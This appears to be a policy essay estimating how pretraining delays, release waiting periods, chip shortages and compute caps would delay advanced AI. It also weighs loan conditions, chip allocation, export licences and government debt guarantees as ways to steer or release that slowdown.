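Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic to sell an older model while a rival sells a newer one, but its researchers kept working through those weeks. The model that starts training in January can use everything they learned since November, and probably more chips too. It should be better than the model Anthropic would have started in November, and about as good as one it would have started in January anyway.

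The company loses the help that the November model would have given its researchers. If that model would have sped up progress by 6%, going without it for 42 days sets the company back two and a half days. This simplified calculation gives about the same answer as Lifland's model.

Waiting periods work better because they apply to every new model, so the help researchers lose during each wait adds up. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They stress that even a 60-day wait would fall well short of Amodei's extra year or two, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

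#### What a chip shortage does in the same model

A chip shortage reduces the computing for experiments as well as for the final training run, so it should slow progress more than a pretraining delay would. The AI Futures Project modelled a similar restriction. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities work to 15% of a company's computing from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, meaning very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. In their example, capabilities work starts with 66% of the computing, so the limit cuts its computing by a factor of 4.4.

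If the delay grows with the logarithm of the cut, the same scale also applies to smaller shortages. TSMC's caution left the world's compute stock about 8% smaller than it might have been, which implies a delay of about 19 days. Companies' spending plans for 2027 imply that the stock will double instead of growing 2.6-fold, a delay of about two months. Those plans reflect lead times as well as caution, and most of that shortfall would appear late in the year.

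| Slowdown | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| Suppliers' caution in 2026 | about 19 days | scaled from the 15% limit |
| Every new model waits 14 days | 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Building slows as planned in 2027 | about 2 months | scaled from the 15% limit |
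| Every new model waits 60–90 days | about 2 months and 3.5–5 months, to the same two milestones | Lifland |
| Capabilities work gets at most 15% of computing | about 1 year | Larsen and Dean |

The 19-day figure is near the top of the earlier range of ten to twenty days, which is somewhat reassuring, but both calculations assume that more computing for research brings steadily more progress. A developer could also shrink the effect by moving chips from serving customers to research, which a limit on capabilities work would forbid.

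So far, the market has probably delayed frontier AI several times longer than Anthropic's pretraining decision did. The stronger chosen measures in the table would cause much longer delays than the market has, but no frontier developer had adopted them by early December. Anthropic's 14-day wait covers only one company, and Lifland's figure for it assumes the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress.

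Moving people to safety research may matter more than either delay. If a company has 500 safety researchers, an extra 19 days gives them about 26 more person-years of work before the same capabilities arrive. Moving 100 people from capabilities to safety for a year gives 100 person-years, minus what they lose while learning the field, and also slows capabilities work a little. RogerDearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, objected for this reason that the announcement was more than a delay.

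### Could anyone steer the brake?

A government or a group of lenders could in principle make a market slowdown depend on danger as well as profit by attaching safety conditions to things that developers need.

#### Loan conditions

Banks already use loans to enforce rules unrelated to repayment. Citigroup and JPMorgan, for example, wrote US chip rules into Bridge Data Centres' draft loan. A similar clause could require a data centre's tenant to report how it uses its computing or to allow independent safety tests.

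Lenders would need something definite to check. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers log every job their chips run, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. They admit that a company determined to cheat could get around the basic version, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

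Loan conditions would often penalize the wrong party, because the borrower is usually a landlord, who would be in default for something its tenant did. Enforcing the condition might also turn a good loan into a bad one, so a bank would be tempted not to enforce it. Google and Meta could avoid the condition by selling ordinary bonds, so it would bind mainly smaller companies.

#### Chip allocation

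Chipmakers have more power than banks to slow the buildout, because a developer can't easily replace TSMC. The AI Futures Project lists the supply of computing among the things a government could control to pace AI development. It suggests using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private companies' production.

TSMC shows no wish to slow AI development on its own, and it can't tell whether a chip will be used to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. Cutting the supply would slow both uses. Moving the same chips from one developer to another would not slow frontier development unless the new owner used them more cautiously.

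#### Export licences

Export rules are the one tool that the US government has already used. The licences it introduced in November stalled loans for data centres in Asia, which slowed building without any change in borrowers' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that earlier in the year Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to release GPT-5.6 in restricted stages after officials found similar capabilities in it. In those two cases the authorities reacted to what the models could do, which lenders have not done.

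Chip licences could carry conditions on security or reporting, but they would not reach American data centres, where American developers do much of their frontier training. Their main use in pacing is to protect the lead that lets the United States slow down. Amodei supports three bills on chip controls, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One of them, the Chip Security Act, aims to make exported chips easier to trace.

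A fourth approach would leave the market slowdown alone and add a limit that takes effect only when there is evidence of danger. IFP, a Washington think tank, proposes thresholds for automated AI research. A developer that crossed one would face incentives to move computing and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI to more users. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes the aim as choosing the speed of progress, which also allows progress to speed up again when security improves.

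### Who might release it?

Governments have so far done more to weaken the slowdown caused by cautious suppliers and lenders than to direct it. The US government gave TSMC $6.6 billion in grants for its Arizona factories under the CHIPS Act of 2022, and Congress raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25% to 35% in 2025. That October, the Department of Energy guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing for AEP's transmission lines. These measures had industrial purposes and little to do with frontier training, but they reduce the risks that make foundries and utilities cautious.

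In November 2026 the Senate was trying to pass a bill that would reform how the country plans and builds power lines before the new Congress met in January. Law professor Vladeck (2026), in *263. Congress Should Press Pause on BAAJA*, called those reforms long overdue but objected that the bill would also sharply limit courts' power to review environmental decisions. Even a good transmission law would take years to produce new lines, so it would have little effect on the pace of AI in 2027.

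Guarantees for data centre debt would work much faster. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government might backstop the financing of AI chips. She quickly withdrew the remark, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

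That refusal came while credit was cheap. A government might think differently after a crash, if many states had unfinished data centres and it was worried about China. If it guaranteed the debt without conditions, it would end the market slowdown just when the slowdown had become large enough to matter.

A government could also attach conditions to its support. Companies that took CHIPS Act grants had to accept limits on expanding their advanced production in China. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting a rule that developers spend 5–20% of their computing on safety research and publish the results.

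If a guarantee cut the interest rate on the debt for a one-gigawatt site's buildings and power by four percentage points, it would save about $450 million a year. Devoting 5% of the site's computing to safety would cost about $425 million of its $8.5 billion yearly cost. A developer that could not otherwise borrow cheaply might accept the guarantee in return for that commitment, but a hyperscaler with its own cash would not need to. Taxpayers would bear the loss if the tenant failed, and the site would open sooner than it would without the guarantee.
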